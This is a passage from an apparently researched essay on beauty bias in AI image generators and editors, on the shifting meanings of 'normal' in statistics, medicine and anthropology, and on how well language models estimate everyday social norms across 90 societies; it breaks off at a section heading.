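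Dinkar and colleagues expected the generators to leave out features with negative labels, but over the whole sample, pictures from negative prompts matched their descriptions at least as well as the others did. Negative descriptions of women gave some of the best matches. The generators do seem to have left out the feature for some prompts. The women in the pictures for "a woman with narrow lips" arguably all had fuller ones, and a request for a man with a hooked nose produced a man with horns. The evidence that generators erase "ugly" features therefore consists mostly of striking individual cases.

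The researchers report that the generators' pictures were rated as more sexualised when a prompt described a supposedly ugly feature, whatever the person's gender. The effect wasn't confined to features called ugly, since flattering descriptions of men also led to more sexualised pictures than neutral descriptions of women did. About 22% of all the rated pictures fell on the sexualised half of the scale, although F-Lite's makers say they trained it only on pictures safe for work.

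Erasure can also be deliberate. Many generators accept a "negative prompt", a list of things to keep out of the picture. The company behind F-Lite suggests a list that includes "disfigured face", and users of other generators commonly add "ugly". These lists are meant to prevent mistakes like extra limbs, but a generator that follows one is also less likely to draw the woman with the scar, even though her scar is not a mistake.

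### Comparing the pictures with people's own ideals

None of these studies asked people outside the West what they wanted to see. Lan, An and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Far East*, recruited 20 Chinese, 7 Japanese and 9 Korean participants and asked each to use three image generators to create "an attractive East Asian woman". The participants also described their own ideal woman and supplied a picture of her. They talked mostly about the eyes and the overall impression of the face. Many wanted fair skin, a gentle manner and natural make-up, and nobody used the word "sexy".

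Of the 675 generated pictures, 43.7% satisfied the person who requested them. The share was 53% for Midjourney v6, 50% for DALL-E 3 and 14% for Stable Diffusion 3. No participant was satisfied with the first attempt.

About half the complaints concerned Western features, such as heavy eye make-up, sharp cheekbones and broad smiles that showed the teeth. Others concerned revealing clothes or costume. One woman asked for a Japanese mother playing with her children in a park and got a mother in a kimono. A Chinese participant wanted a plump woman and tried "plump", "fat", "chubby" and even "80kg", but the woman stayed slim. Another asked for a beautiful middle-aged woman, but the generators drew either a girl or a girl with a few wrinkles. Slimness, youth and the doll-like skin that some participants disliked are all part of the global ideal that Widdows describes, so complaints about them fit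 her account better than complaints about Western noses do.

The participants were mostly young and had all been to university. The researchers asked them to look for bias, which probably increased the number of complaints. Some complaints also reflected the participants' own biases, such as objections that a woman looked Thai or that her skin was too dark. A generator that matched their ideals would draw fair-skinned women by default, and a dark-skinned woman in Seoul might reasonably object to that. All three generators now have newer versions, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with them.

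### Naming a country

The clothes people wear change most clearly when an image prompt names a country. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, used DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro to generate pictures of people from 206 countries doing five ordinary activities, including cooking, jogging and working on a laptop. Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 pictures, including 70% of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65% of those for South Asia. In about 16% of the jogging and football pictures, someone wore clothes unsuitable for sport.

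Many people in the Gulf and in India wear traditional clothes every day, and Alsudais didn't compare the pictures with what people in each country wear, so 70% isn't an error rate. The sports pictures are better evidence of a fault, because people rarely play football in ceremonial robes. The newer generator, Gemini 3 Pro, showed traditional dress slightly less often than DALL-E 3 (26% against 31%), but showed people in unsuitable sports clothes more often (18% against 14%).

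OpenAI's system introduces some of the traditional dress when it expands a user's request, before passing it to DALL-E 3. For instance, a request for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home became a request for a couple in "traditional Saudi Arabian attire". The word "traditional" appeared in half of the expanded requests that led to images of traditional dress and in only 17% of the others.

The tools developers use to check pictures may make matters worse. Alsudais found that CLIP and two other models generally gave pictures higher match scores for a prompt naming a country if the people in them wore traditional dress. A developer who selected pictures by these scores would end up with more pictures of people in traditional dress.

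People who know a country often notice other errors. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), groups from eight countries evaluated pictures of their own cultures and often complained about the clothing. South Koreans found Chinese and Japanese elements in pictures of Korea. Swiss evaluators accepted a stereotypical, idealised Switzerland because the country promotes the same image to tourists, while Ugandans feared that stereotypes would harm their tourism. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion dressed people from poorer countries in much the same clothes, such as sombreros for Mexicans, whatever they were doing.

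Naming a country in the prompt also changes the face in the generated image. The software that Alvero and colleagues used scored "Nigerian" faces below "Black" ones, "Mexican" faces below "Hispanic/Latino" ones and "Korean" faces above "East Asian" ones. These differences would be hard to explain if the generators had only added costume to a standard face for each region. But they don't show that the generators had learned what Nigerians or Koreans find attractive, because every human rater in the study was American. A better test would be to ask people in Lagos to rate generated pictures of "a beautiful woman" and "a beautiful woman in Nigeria", cropped to show only the face, alongside photographs of women whom other people in Lagos had chosen as beautiful.

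### Edits nobody asked for

An editing tool starts with a particular person's face, so users can see what it has changed. Smith, for example, asked for a dog and got a different face as well. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such changes happen. It used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven ethnic groups, two sexes and six age bands. Three open editing models each applied 20 instructions to every portrait, producing 5,040 edited pictures. The instructions were to show the person as, for example, a senior executive, a cleaner or someone waiting near a priority seat, and none mentioned skin colour, ethnicity or sex.

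Each editor lightened the person's skin in 62% to 71% of its results. Skin became lighter in 72% to 75% of the pictures of Indian and Black people, 54% of those of East Asians and 44% of those of white people. About 14% of the edited pictures of Indians showed a person who seemed to be from a different ethnic group, compared with 1% of those of white people.

Two AI models made these judgments, and they probably exaggerated the lightening. They scored skin from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change. On a sample of 500 pictures, their averages for the three editors were between 3.5 and 3.6, while people's averages were about 3.2. But people also found that the change differed by ethnic group. Brighter lighting might explain some of the lightening, since executives' portraits often look like studio photographs and white people's skin became lighter too. But it wouldn't easily explain why someone's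 apparent ethnicity changed.

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) examined over-editing, which means changes beyond the ones requested. The models over-edited men more than women, and in one of the two photo collections every model over-edited dark-skinned men the most. In most cases they also over-edited older faces more than younger ones. Most of the models made the requested change about equally well for everyone, so a test that checked only for that change would have missed these differences.

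Seo and colleagues measured skin, ethnicity, sex and age, but not attractiveness. Their results confirm that editors often alter faces without being asked. They don't show whether the changes usually make people better looking, as Smith felt hers were meant to. If editors do beautify people, this could affect more than the user's feelings. In *Beauty and the Bias* (2025), all but two of the multimodal models tested showed stronger gender bias when judging beautified faces than when judging the originals.

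Users can partly prevent image editors from changing their appearance by describing what should stay the same. Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's skin, eyes, nose, lips, hair and other features to each instruction. With the editor that had altered people most, this reduced the change in apparent ethnicity by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black people and 1.23 for Indians, but by only 0.06 for white people, whose apparent ethnicity had hardly changed without the descriptions. The descriptions also made the editors worse at carrying out the requested edit, by 0.43 points on average. A Black user who wants to add a dog to her picture may therefore have to describe her own face first and accept a worse edit.

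## Three meanings of "normal"

People use "normal" to mean what is common, what works properly or what others accept. The statistical meaning requires a reference population, the functional meaning requires an account of what a part of the body or mind is for, and the social meaning requires a group with norms of conduct. An editing program that lightens an Indian woman's skin probably moves her closer to the faces that are common in its training pictures. This makes her look more normal only in the statistical sense, because nothing was wrong with her skin and nobody had objected to it.

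Chaney, in *The 200-year search for normal people*, gives the example of a child who sleepwalks. In an American poll, only 2% of schoolchildren did so several nights a week or more, yet people may call it normal because it isn't considered unhealthy. The meanings can come apart in other ways too:

| Case | Common? | Working properly? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth decay at forty | Yes | No | Yes |
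| Frequent sleepwalking in a child | No | Usually | Yes |
| Picking one's nose | Yes | Yes | Not in company |
| Writing with the left hand in a strict school in 1900 | No | Yes | No |

A speaker can switch meanings in the middle of an argument without noticing:

- Hardly anyone eats every meal alone, so it isn't normal.
- When something isn't normal, something is wrong.
- So something is wrong with people who eat every meal alone.

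The first line is about how common something is, but the second is believable only if "not normal" means that something isn't working. The conclusion follows only if both lines use "normal" in the same way.

Sometimes what is common does become a requirement. Philosophy Talk's *On Being Normal* gives a hypothetical example in which the average Olympic runner practises ten hours a day, so anyone who wants to compete can expect to have to do the same. That inference is reasonable because a runner who trains much less will probably lose, but it doesn't extend to having lunch with other people, which isn't a competition.

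### The average man

Before 1800, according to Chaney, "normal" was a mathematical word for a right angle. Scientists began to apply it to people in the nineteenth century, when they were collecting statistics on subjects from height to crime. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874) prepared the way for this use with his idea of the "average man".

Jahoda (2015), in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences*, traces the idea to astronomy. Repeated measurements of a star's position scatter around the true position, but the errors tend to cancel out, so the average measurement is the best estimate. Quetelet treated measurements of people the same way. 99% Invisible reports that he averaged the chests of 5,738 Scottish soldiers and got 39¾ inches. But unlike a star's position, the soldiers' chests had no single true value for the average to estimate.

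Quetelet at first called the average man a fiction, but later treated him as a real type, and as the most moral, intelligent and beautiful of men. *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science* (2016) quotes his claim that whatever deviated from this man "would constitute deformity and disease". Some of his contemporaries derided this. Kant had been more careful, since he thought a figure matching the average was merely free of faults.

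The average man would also be very hard to find. Suppose that people count as average on one measure if they fall in the middle 30% of the population, and that ten such measures are independent, so that knowing one is no help in guessing another. The proportion of people who are average on all ten is then

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.0000059$$

or about 6 in a million.

Body measurements are not independent. Tall men tend to have long arms, for example, so a man of average height is more likely to have arms of average length. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) tested how many men were average on several measurements at once, using records of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He chose ten measurements useful for designing clothes and counted a man as roughly average on one if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that included between 24% and 42% of the men, depending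 on the measurement. He then applied the measurements one at a time, dropping the men who were not average. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height, 302 of those also had an average chest circumference, and 143 of those also had an average sleeve length. Three men were average on the first eight measurements, two on the first nine, and none on all ten.

If the measurements had been independent and each had kept 30% of the men, we would expect 0.08 men to remain after all nine. Two remained, so the correlations between measurements raised the number, but it was still very small. Daniels was writing about clothing, though people often retell this as a story about pilots and cockpits. He added that measurements for cockpits would have given much the same result.

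*Are You Normal?*, from Probably Overthinking It, repeats the exercise with 4,086 men and 1,986 women whom the American military measured in 2010 and 2011. Again, nobody was average on all ten measurements, even though the band for women was wider.

The reason is that if we express each measure in standard deviations, the average squared distance from the mean is 1 for a single measure and *n* for *n* independent ones. A typical person is therefore about √*n* standard deviations from the average person, or 3.2 when there are ten measures. For the same reason, the composite faces that Langlois and Roggman made by averaging photographs had proportions that hardly any real person has. Someone who sleeps, eats, works, spends and worries an average amount would also be rare.

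### Norma

In 1945 the American Museum of Natural History in New York exhibited Norma, a statue by the gynaecologist Robert Dickinson and the sculptor Abram Belskie. Time's *The Shape We're In* described her as a composite of 15,000 American women aged about 18. She was 5 feet 3½ inches tall and had a 26.4-inch waist. Her makers meant her to represent "native white" Americans, so she was not the average of all young women in the country.

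A Cleveland newspaper then held a contest to find a living woman with Norma's proportions. None of the 3,864 women who entered was average on all nine measurements, and fewer than 40 were close to average on even five. The newspaper gave the prize to Martha Skidmore, a theatre cashier. *Norma and Normman* (Alex, 2024) says the newspaper reported that she liked to dance, swim and bowl, as if her hobbies were average too. It also says a preacher gave a sermon on the statue's presumably normal religious beliefs.

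The average became a beauty ideal once there was a prize for matching it. None of the women who entered matched it, although it was calculated from measurements of women like them.

### Working properly

Doctors need a meaning of "normal" that doesn't depend on how many people are ill. The American philosopher Christopher Boorse offered one in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977). He defines normality relative to a reference class, which is an age group of one sex of a species, such as women in their thirties. The function of an organ or process is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that class. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform its functions at least as efficiently as is typical for the class. A heart that pumps far less than is typical for the person's age and sex is therefore diseased, but one that pumps unusually well is healthy even though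 it is rare.

Boorse thinks this makes health a matter of biology, not values. A disease can even be good for someone, as cowpox was for a milkmaid during a smallpox epidemic.

The definition still depends on statistics, because it refers to what is "typical", and this causes trouble when a defect becomes common. In several East Asian cities, more than 80% of school-leavers are short-sighted. Boorse can call their eyes abnormal because he compares them with the eyes of the whole species. But if short-sightedness became as common everywhere, their eyes would work with typical efficiency, and Boorse's definition would count them as healthy even though they saw no better than before.

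The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem raised a more basic objection in *The Normal and the Pathological*, first published in 1943. He argued that a way of functioning is good or bad only in relation to an environment. He describes a nurse with low blood pressure who does her job well in town and notices a problem only on holiday in the mountains. For Canguilhem, health is the ability to cope when conditions change and to settle into a new way of functioning, so someone can be within the usual range on every measurement and still not be very healthy.

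Boorse could answer that functions should be judged in the environment typical of the species, but people live in deserts, on high plateaus and in offices. Choosing one of these as the proper place to test a human body is partly a decision about how people ought to live. This supports Canguilhem's remark that "the concept of normal is itself normative", quoted in *To Normalize is to Impose a Requirement on an Existence*. His objection is weaker for clear failures, such as a heart that stops, because these are failures in every environment.

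*To Normalize is to Impose a Requirement on an Existence* advises health professionals to think twice before they use the word with patients. Laboratory reports show why. A "normal range" for a blood test usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in 20 falls outside it. Someone in perfect health who takes 20 independent tests has a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

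of getting at least one "abnormal" result. The laboratory means that the value is uncommon, but the patient may well hear that she is ill.

### What a society accepts

Benedict applied her moral relativism to normality too, calling the normal "a variant of the concept of the good". As evidence, *Anthropology and the Abnormal* describes peoples who honoured what Americans of 1934 would have treated as illness. In Siberia and elsewhere, people who fell into trances could become respected shamans. Kwakiutl chiefs boasted of their greatness and gave away or destroyed property to shame their rivals, which she compared to megalomania.

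She also describes the reverse case. On the Melanesian island of Dobu, she reports, everyone feared poison and sorcery, and people who were given food would politely ask how they should repay the giver if it poisoned them. One man there was cheerful, liked work and enjoyed helping others, and his neighbours thought him silly and definitely crazy.

Benedict took both portraits from other anthropologists, Franz Boas for the Kwakiutl and Reo Fortune for Dobu, and later fieldwork suggests they were exaggerated. In the 1950s Helen Codere described a friendly, joking side of Kwakiutl life that Benedict had left out. Codere also showed that the gift-giving contests grew after Europeans arrived, when new goods became plentiful and disease had killed many of the people who held titles. So what Benedict presented as the settled character of a people was partly a response to upheaval.

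The psychiatric part of her argument met a stronger challenge in 1976 from the anthropologist Jane Murphy, who had worked with Yupik people in Alaska and Yoruba people in Nigeria. Both peoples had a word for insanity and applied it to much the same conduct as Americans did, such as talking to oneself, refusing to speak, or believing things that everyone else found bizarre. They also distinguished it from a shaman's trance. One Alaskan said that a healing shaman is out of his mind "but he is not crazy". If each society simply defined madness for itself, we would expect the lists of symptoms to differ widely.

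The trances therefore show that an outsider can mistake an approved, temporary and controlled performance for madness, not that madness is normal in some places. Benedict's account is more plausible for traits like boastfulness, generosity and suspicion, which needn't involve any malfunction and which a society can reward in larger or smaller amounts.

### Between the average and the ideal

Bear and Knobe found that mixing the three meanings of "normal" is part of how people use the word, not an occasional mistake. They asked 92 people, recruited online, about 20 quantities. A third estimated the average, a third gave the ideal amount, and the rest said what was normal.

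| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34.8 | 67.7 | 52.0 |
| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 34.6 | 3.5 | 16.0 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| Books read a year | 10.1 | 26.2 | 9.9 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount was between the average and the ideal. By these figures, someone who tells 15 lies a week tells fewer than average but more than the normal amount. Each participant answered only one kind of question, so nobody could have produced the pattern by deliberately choosing a normal amount between their own answers for the average and the ideal.

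The pattern has exceptions. The wait for the doctor that people considered normal was slightly longer than their estimate of the average wait, and the number of books they considered normal was slightly below the average. The researchers also picked topics where they expected the average and the ideal to differ. Across all 20 topics, the average had about twice as much influence on the normal amount as the ideal did.

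These answers can't show that an ideal changes what people consider normal, so Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", that participants had no existing opinion about. Participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one worked for hunting. The researchers varied which lengths were common and which earned an A. When participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, both the common length and the best length influenced their choices. The best length did not influence other participants, who were asked to show an average stagnar. People can therefore separate the average from the ideal, but they tend to combine the two when judging what is normal.

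People also infer that what is common is right. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes an experiment in which children aged 4 to 13 learned that most members of a group listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained this with remarks like "that's not allowed", though nobody had mentioned a rule.

### Homosexuality

In December 1973, the board of the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its manual of mental disorders. Opponents forced a vote of the members the following year, and 58% of those who voted supported the board. Critics have since mocked the idea that a vote could cure an illness.

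Psychiatrists could not have determined whether homosexuality was a disorder by counting people. Gay people were a minority before and after the decision, but left-handed people are a minority too, and left-handedness is not a disorder. The psychiatrists did not simply follow public opinion either. In a national survey that year, about seven in ten Americans called homosexual relations always wrong, so homosexuality was still socially abnormal in most of the United States when it was removed from the manual.

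The dispute was mainly about function. Psychiatrists had based their view largely on patients, who were unhappy enough to seek treatment or had been sent for it. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared 30 gay men who were not patients with 30 heterosexual men of similar age, intelligence and education. Experts who read the men's personality tests without knowing whose they were could not tell which men were gay. Robert Spitzer, who drafted the change to the manual, argued that a condition is a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or generally impairs a person's ability to function, and that homosexuality did neither.

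Under Boorse's definition, exclusive homosexuality might count as a disease if one function of sexual desire is reproduction. Boorse accepted this possibility but denied that it would make homosexuality bad or in need of treatment. Biologists may find his definition useful, but a psychiatric manual guides decisions about whom to treat, and Spitzer's question about harm suits that purpose better.

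Distress is also an imperfect test, because other people can cause it. Until 1987, the association kept some form of diagnosis for people distressed by their own homosexuality. As early as 1934, Benedict wrote that homosexual people filled honourable roles well in societies that gave them such roles, but suffered from the contempt of societies that despised them.

### Hearing voices

In a 2015 study, the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann and her colleagues interviewed 60 people who heard voices and had a serious psychotic disorder, 20 each in San Mateo, California; Accra, Ghana; and Chennai, India. The Americans tended to describe their voices as symptoms of a diseased brain, and often as violent. None of them said the experience was mainly positive, but half the Ghanaians did, many of whom heard God. In Chennai, more than half heard relatives, who might scold them or tell them to do the housework.

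The study suggests that the same kind of malfunction can be more or less frightening depending on what people around the patient believe about voices. But the sample was small, with twenty people per city, and the patients differed in their treatment and family circumstances as well as their culture. The study also doesn't show that psychosis is normal in Accra or Chennai, because everyone in it was ill.

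Many people who hear voices have no disorder. In 1971 the Welsh doctor Dewi Rees reported interviews with nearly 300 widows and widowers, about 13% of whom had heard their dead husband or wife speak. Most of those who had sensed their dead spouse in some way had told nobody. The experience was fairly common and usually harmless, but the people who had it seem to have doubted that others would accept it.

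### Eye contact

Autistic people make less eye contact than others on average, and clinicians treat unusual eye contact as one sign of autism. The sign is statistical, so it doesn't show what, if anything, has gone wrong when a particular person looks away.

Looking at someone's eyes helps most people learn what that person is attending to and feeling. If an autistic man misses this information, his way of looking serves him less well. However, some autistic adults say that they find eye contact painful, or that they can't follow a conversation while making eye contact. Looking away helps these adults understand the other person, which is what eye contact is supposed to do. This is close to Canguilhem's case of the nurse, because how well looking away works depends partly on whether the other person minds.

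Whether people mind limited eye contact varies by culture. In 2013, Akechi and colleagues found that Japanese adults rated a face looking straight at them as angrier and less approachable than Finnish adults did. The same amount of eye contact might therefore seem evasive in Finland but polite in Japan, though a Japanese clinician could still notice a child who looked at faces much less than other Japanese children.

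Some therapists have rewarded autistic children for looking people in the eye. A child who learns to make eye contact may get on better with teachers who expect it, but may also take in less of what those teachers say.

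## How everyday norms differ and how well models know them

Researchers can find out whether a society accepts a behaviour by asking its members, but it is harder to find out this way whether the behaviour works properly. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues questioned 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024 for the Global Study of Everyday Norms. They describe the results in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025).

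The researchers combined 15 behaviours, including talking, crying, flirting and arguing, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview, to create 150 scenarios. Participants rated scenarios on a six-step scale from extremely inappropriate (coded −2.5) to extremely appropriate (+2.5). The ratings measure how appropriate people consider a behaviour, not how often they do it. Each person rated only some of the scenarios, so the average for one scenario in one society is based on about 54 ratings.

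### What people judge alike

People in different societies ranked the scenarios in much the same order. Ratings varied far more between situations than between societies, so someone who moves abroad can expect most everyday behaviour to be received much as it was at home.

The choice of situations may exaggerate this agreement. Libraries, cinemas and job interviews are modern institutions that work similarly in many countries. Ratings of conduct at a wedding, in a temple or at a meal with in-laws might differ more.

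People also agreed about what was wrong with a behaviour. Participants chose what someone who disapproved of it would consider the main problem, and the options included "vulgar", "inconsiderate" and "lacks sense". Most chose "vulgar" for kissing in a job interview, "inconsiderate" for laughing out loud in a library, and "lacks sense" for reading a newspaper at the cinema. When the researchers split the societies in half by moral outlook, the two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense.

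How vulgar something seems depends mostly on the behaviour itself. The situation accounted for only 9% of the variation in how vulgar the scenarios seemed, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. Cursing seems coarse almost anywhere, but whether laughter seems inconsiderate depends on whether people nearby are trying to read.

### What varies

Societies differ in how much weight they give these concerns. The researchers measured this with nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. People who put the individual's welfare or freedom above loyalty, authority and purity scored higher on what the researchers call individualistic morality. Ethiopia had the lowest average and Sweden the highest.

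Societies with higher scores were generally more permissive. The difference in moral outlook between Ethiopia and Sweden corresponds to an estimated gap of about 0.9 points in the average rating. The gap tends to be wider for vulgar behaviour and narrower for inconsiderate behaviour. An Ethiopian in Stockholm might therefore be more surprised by couples kissing in the park than by how people react to noise in a library.

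High-scoring societies were also relatively strict about behaviour that seemed pointless. This effect almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common each behaviour was. People there may disapprove of odd behaviour because they infer that what is common is right, like the children who objected to a group member's unusual taste in music.

Everyday norms change slowly. For 22 societies, the researchers could compare their ratings with those from a 2000–2003 survey. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, and listening to music on headphones in 21. Flirting and arguing had become less acceptable in more than four-fifths. But the largest average change, for crying, was only 0.56 points.

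People had become less tolerant of vulgar behaviour, although the researchers had expected them to become more tolerant. The researchers suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of offending others.

More than half of the participants were students, and local researchers mostly recruited participants by email, on social media or through survey companies. The samples don't represent whole populations, although participants' answers about religion and personal freedom matched representative surveys fairly well. In Saudi Arabia the researchers had to leave out questions about kissing, and in Kuwait they had to leave out questions about kissing and flirting, so opinion on these behaviours may vary more than the figures suggest.

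### Tight and loose cultures

The older ratings come from a survey of 6,823 people in 33 nations, reported in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, 2011). A tight culture has stronger norms than a loose one and less tolerance for people who break them. Participants judged their country on six statements, including "People in this country almost always comply with social norms."

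Pakistan was the tightest nation, at 12.3, and Ukraine was the loosest, at 1.6. The United States scored 5.1. Some results contradict stereotypes. For example, Norway (9.5) was tighter than Japan (8.6) and China (7.9).

Gelfand's main finding is that tight nations have tended to face more threats. After she allowed for national wealth, tightness correlated at 0.47 with natural disasters and at 0.41 with territorial threats from neighbours since 1918. She thinks this is because people in danger need strict rules to coordinate. The highest correlation, 0.77, was with population density in 1500, but its significance level suggests it rests on only about a dozen nations. These correlations can't show what caused what, and Gelfand thinks the influence probably runs in both directions.

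A tightness score measures how firmly people hold to their norms, not what those norms are, so two tight societies could have opposite rules about looking an elder in the eye. Tightness also varies within countries. *Where You Are Is Who You Are?* reports that Mississippi and Alabama are among the tightest American states, and California and Oregon are among the loosest.

The scores are fairly stable. In 26 societies, they correlated at 0.71 with scores on the same six statements collected about twenty years later. *Individual costs and community benefits* reports that tighter countries had lower rates of infection and death from COVID-19.

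An experiment gave the theory less support. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues, 2026) used data from 16,089 people in 42 countries. Some read one of three messages about what other people think or do about climate change, and the rest read a passage from *Great Expectations*. If people in tight cultures respond more to norms, the messages should have had more effect there.

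These messages had no consistent advantage in tight cultures. One told people how many of their compatriots considered climate change an emergency. It raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points out of 100 in loose countries and had no clear effect in tight ones. Another message showed the opposite pattern, and neither difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. However, nobody disapproves when a participant ignores a message on a screen, so the experiment tested persuasion more than fear of a neighbour's reaction, which matters more in Gelfand's account.

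### Predicting what Americans think

Language models predict norms in the United States very well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios that 555 Americans had rated from 0 to 9, with each person rating 50. The researchers asked four models to estimate the average American rating of each scenario, and measured how far each model and each person was from the true average.

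GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 people. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each more accurate than at least 98% of those people.

The comparison favored the models, because people gave their own opinions while the models tried to guess the average, and the researchers averaged five answers from each model. Still, the results show that text contains a great deal of information about American manners.

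GPT-4.5 estimated that Americans would rate the acceptability of reading in church at 2.7, but they rated it 6.4, perhaps because respondents pictured people reading hymns and prayers. All four models rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did. The researchers suspect that films and novels show people kissing in cinemas more often than they show others complaining about it. The models' errors tended to go in the same direction, so, as with face ratings, asking a second chatbot is a poor way to check the first one's answer.

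### Ninety societies

A model can predict ratings well in any one country without knowing how countries differ, because it can learn what nearly everyone agrees on, for example that crying suits a funeral better than a job interview. Earlier benchmarks such as NormAd, which tested models on etiquette from 75 countries, mostly sorted behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, so they can't show how much countries differ on a given behaviour.

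Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models' estimates with the Global Study's results. They asked each model to estimate the average rating of each of the 150 scenarios in each of the 90 societies, and averaged five answers for each estimate.

Compression means that a model estimates the differences between societies as smaller than surveys measure them to be. For each scenario, the researchers calculated the ratio

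$$C = \frac{\text{SD of the model's estimates across societies}}{\text{SD of the survey averages across societies}}$$

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A ratio of 1 means that the model spreads the societies out as much as the survey does, and a lower ratio means compression.

| Model | Average ratio *C* | Correlation with the survey, between societies | Correlation with the survey, within a society |
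|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models were good at ordering the 150 scenarios within one society (last column) but poor at ordering the societies on a single scenario (the column before it). Random error in the survey explains little of the poor result, since even perfect estimates would have correlated with the survey averages at about 0.90.

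Suppose that people rate kissing in a park at +1.3 in one society and −0.7 in another, and that the world average is +0.7 (invented figures). A model that gets their order right but halves each society's distance from the world average will estimate +1.0 and 0.0, a gap of 1 point instead of 2. A couple using these estimates to plan a trip to the second society would wrongly conclude that people there have no strong view, when they disapprove.

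This example makes the models look better than they were, because they often got the order wrong too. On average, they reproduced only 17% to 44% of a society's differences from the world average, depending on the model and region. A real gap of 2 points would therefore usually appear as much less than 1 in their answers.

The models' advantage over individual people also shrank outside the United States. On average across the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a society's ratings than 82% of that society's respondents did. GPT-5.4 outperformed only 46% of respondents on average, and 2% in the society where it did worst.

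The models were also poor at estimating how norms have changed. When asked for estimates for about 2003 as well as the present, they got the direction of change right for 46% to 65% of scenarios. Guessing that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right for 56%.

### Kissing, talking and the language of the question

The models estimated differences between societies much better for some behaviours than for others. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at only 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other models.

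The models did best on behaviour that people call vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies disagreed about each scenario. This may be because people write more about how societies differ on such behaviour. A travel guide will probably warn couples about kissing in public, but it may not mention how much people talk on the bus. The survey covered only 15 behaviours, though, so the pattern could partly reflect which ones the researchers chose.

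All these questions were in English. For 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the researchers repeated them in a language used in the local survey. The correlation between societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and compression decreased for every model but didn't disappear. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 rose the most, from 0.41 to 0.82.

The researchers also asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Asking about each country in its own language widened the differences between countries, which brought them closer to the survey for two models but not for the other two. A language can shift all of a model's ratings up or down, so the added differences can come from the language rather than from knowledge of the countries.

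Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a clear test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models recovered the measured differences between the countries, in English or Arabic. If a model had fully reproduced them, its estimated gaps would have risen by 1 point for every point of difference in the survey. The actual figures were between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, close to no relationship. The comparison couldn't include kissing, the behaviour the models estimated most accurately, because it wasn't in the Saudi survey.

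### When the question names no society

Users seldom say where they live when they ask whether something is acceptable. Eriksson and colleagues tested how models respond in that case by having each model rate the 150 scenarios again with no society named, then comparing those ratings with the ones it had given for each of the 90 societies.

Three models' answers were closest to the ones they had given for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States a close second. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches. The models' American ratings were quite far from their average for other societies, so treating America as a typical country doesn't explain the match.

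However, the answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said. Among the 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in how closely its real ratings matched a model's answers. The default answers were therefore closer to each model's own estimate of American norms than to Americans' real ratings. Someone in Ohio who asks whether it is rude to take a phone call in a restaurant can't assume that the default answer reflects American norms, and people in several other countries may get a better match.

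### Are models better on rich countries?

All four models made smaller errors for countries that score higher on the Human Development Index, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. The models may have seen more training text from rich countries, but the correlations alone don't show that this explains the smaller errors.

But the ratings from more developed societies also tended to be closer to the world average and differed more between scenarios, which made them easier to predict. The larger differences helped because the models exaggerated the differences between scenarios, making them 1.3 to 1.6 times as large as in the survey, so their estimates fit best where people draw sharp distinctions. Adjusting for both features removed most of the link with development, and for some models all of it.

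The models may still know some countries better than others. Development and sharp distinctions are so closely correlated that 85 societies are too few to separate their effects cleanly.

### Why models compress

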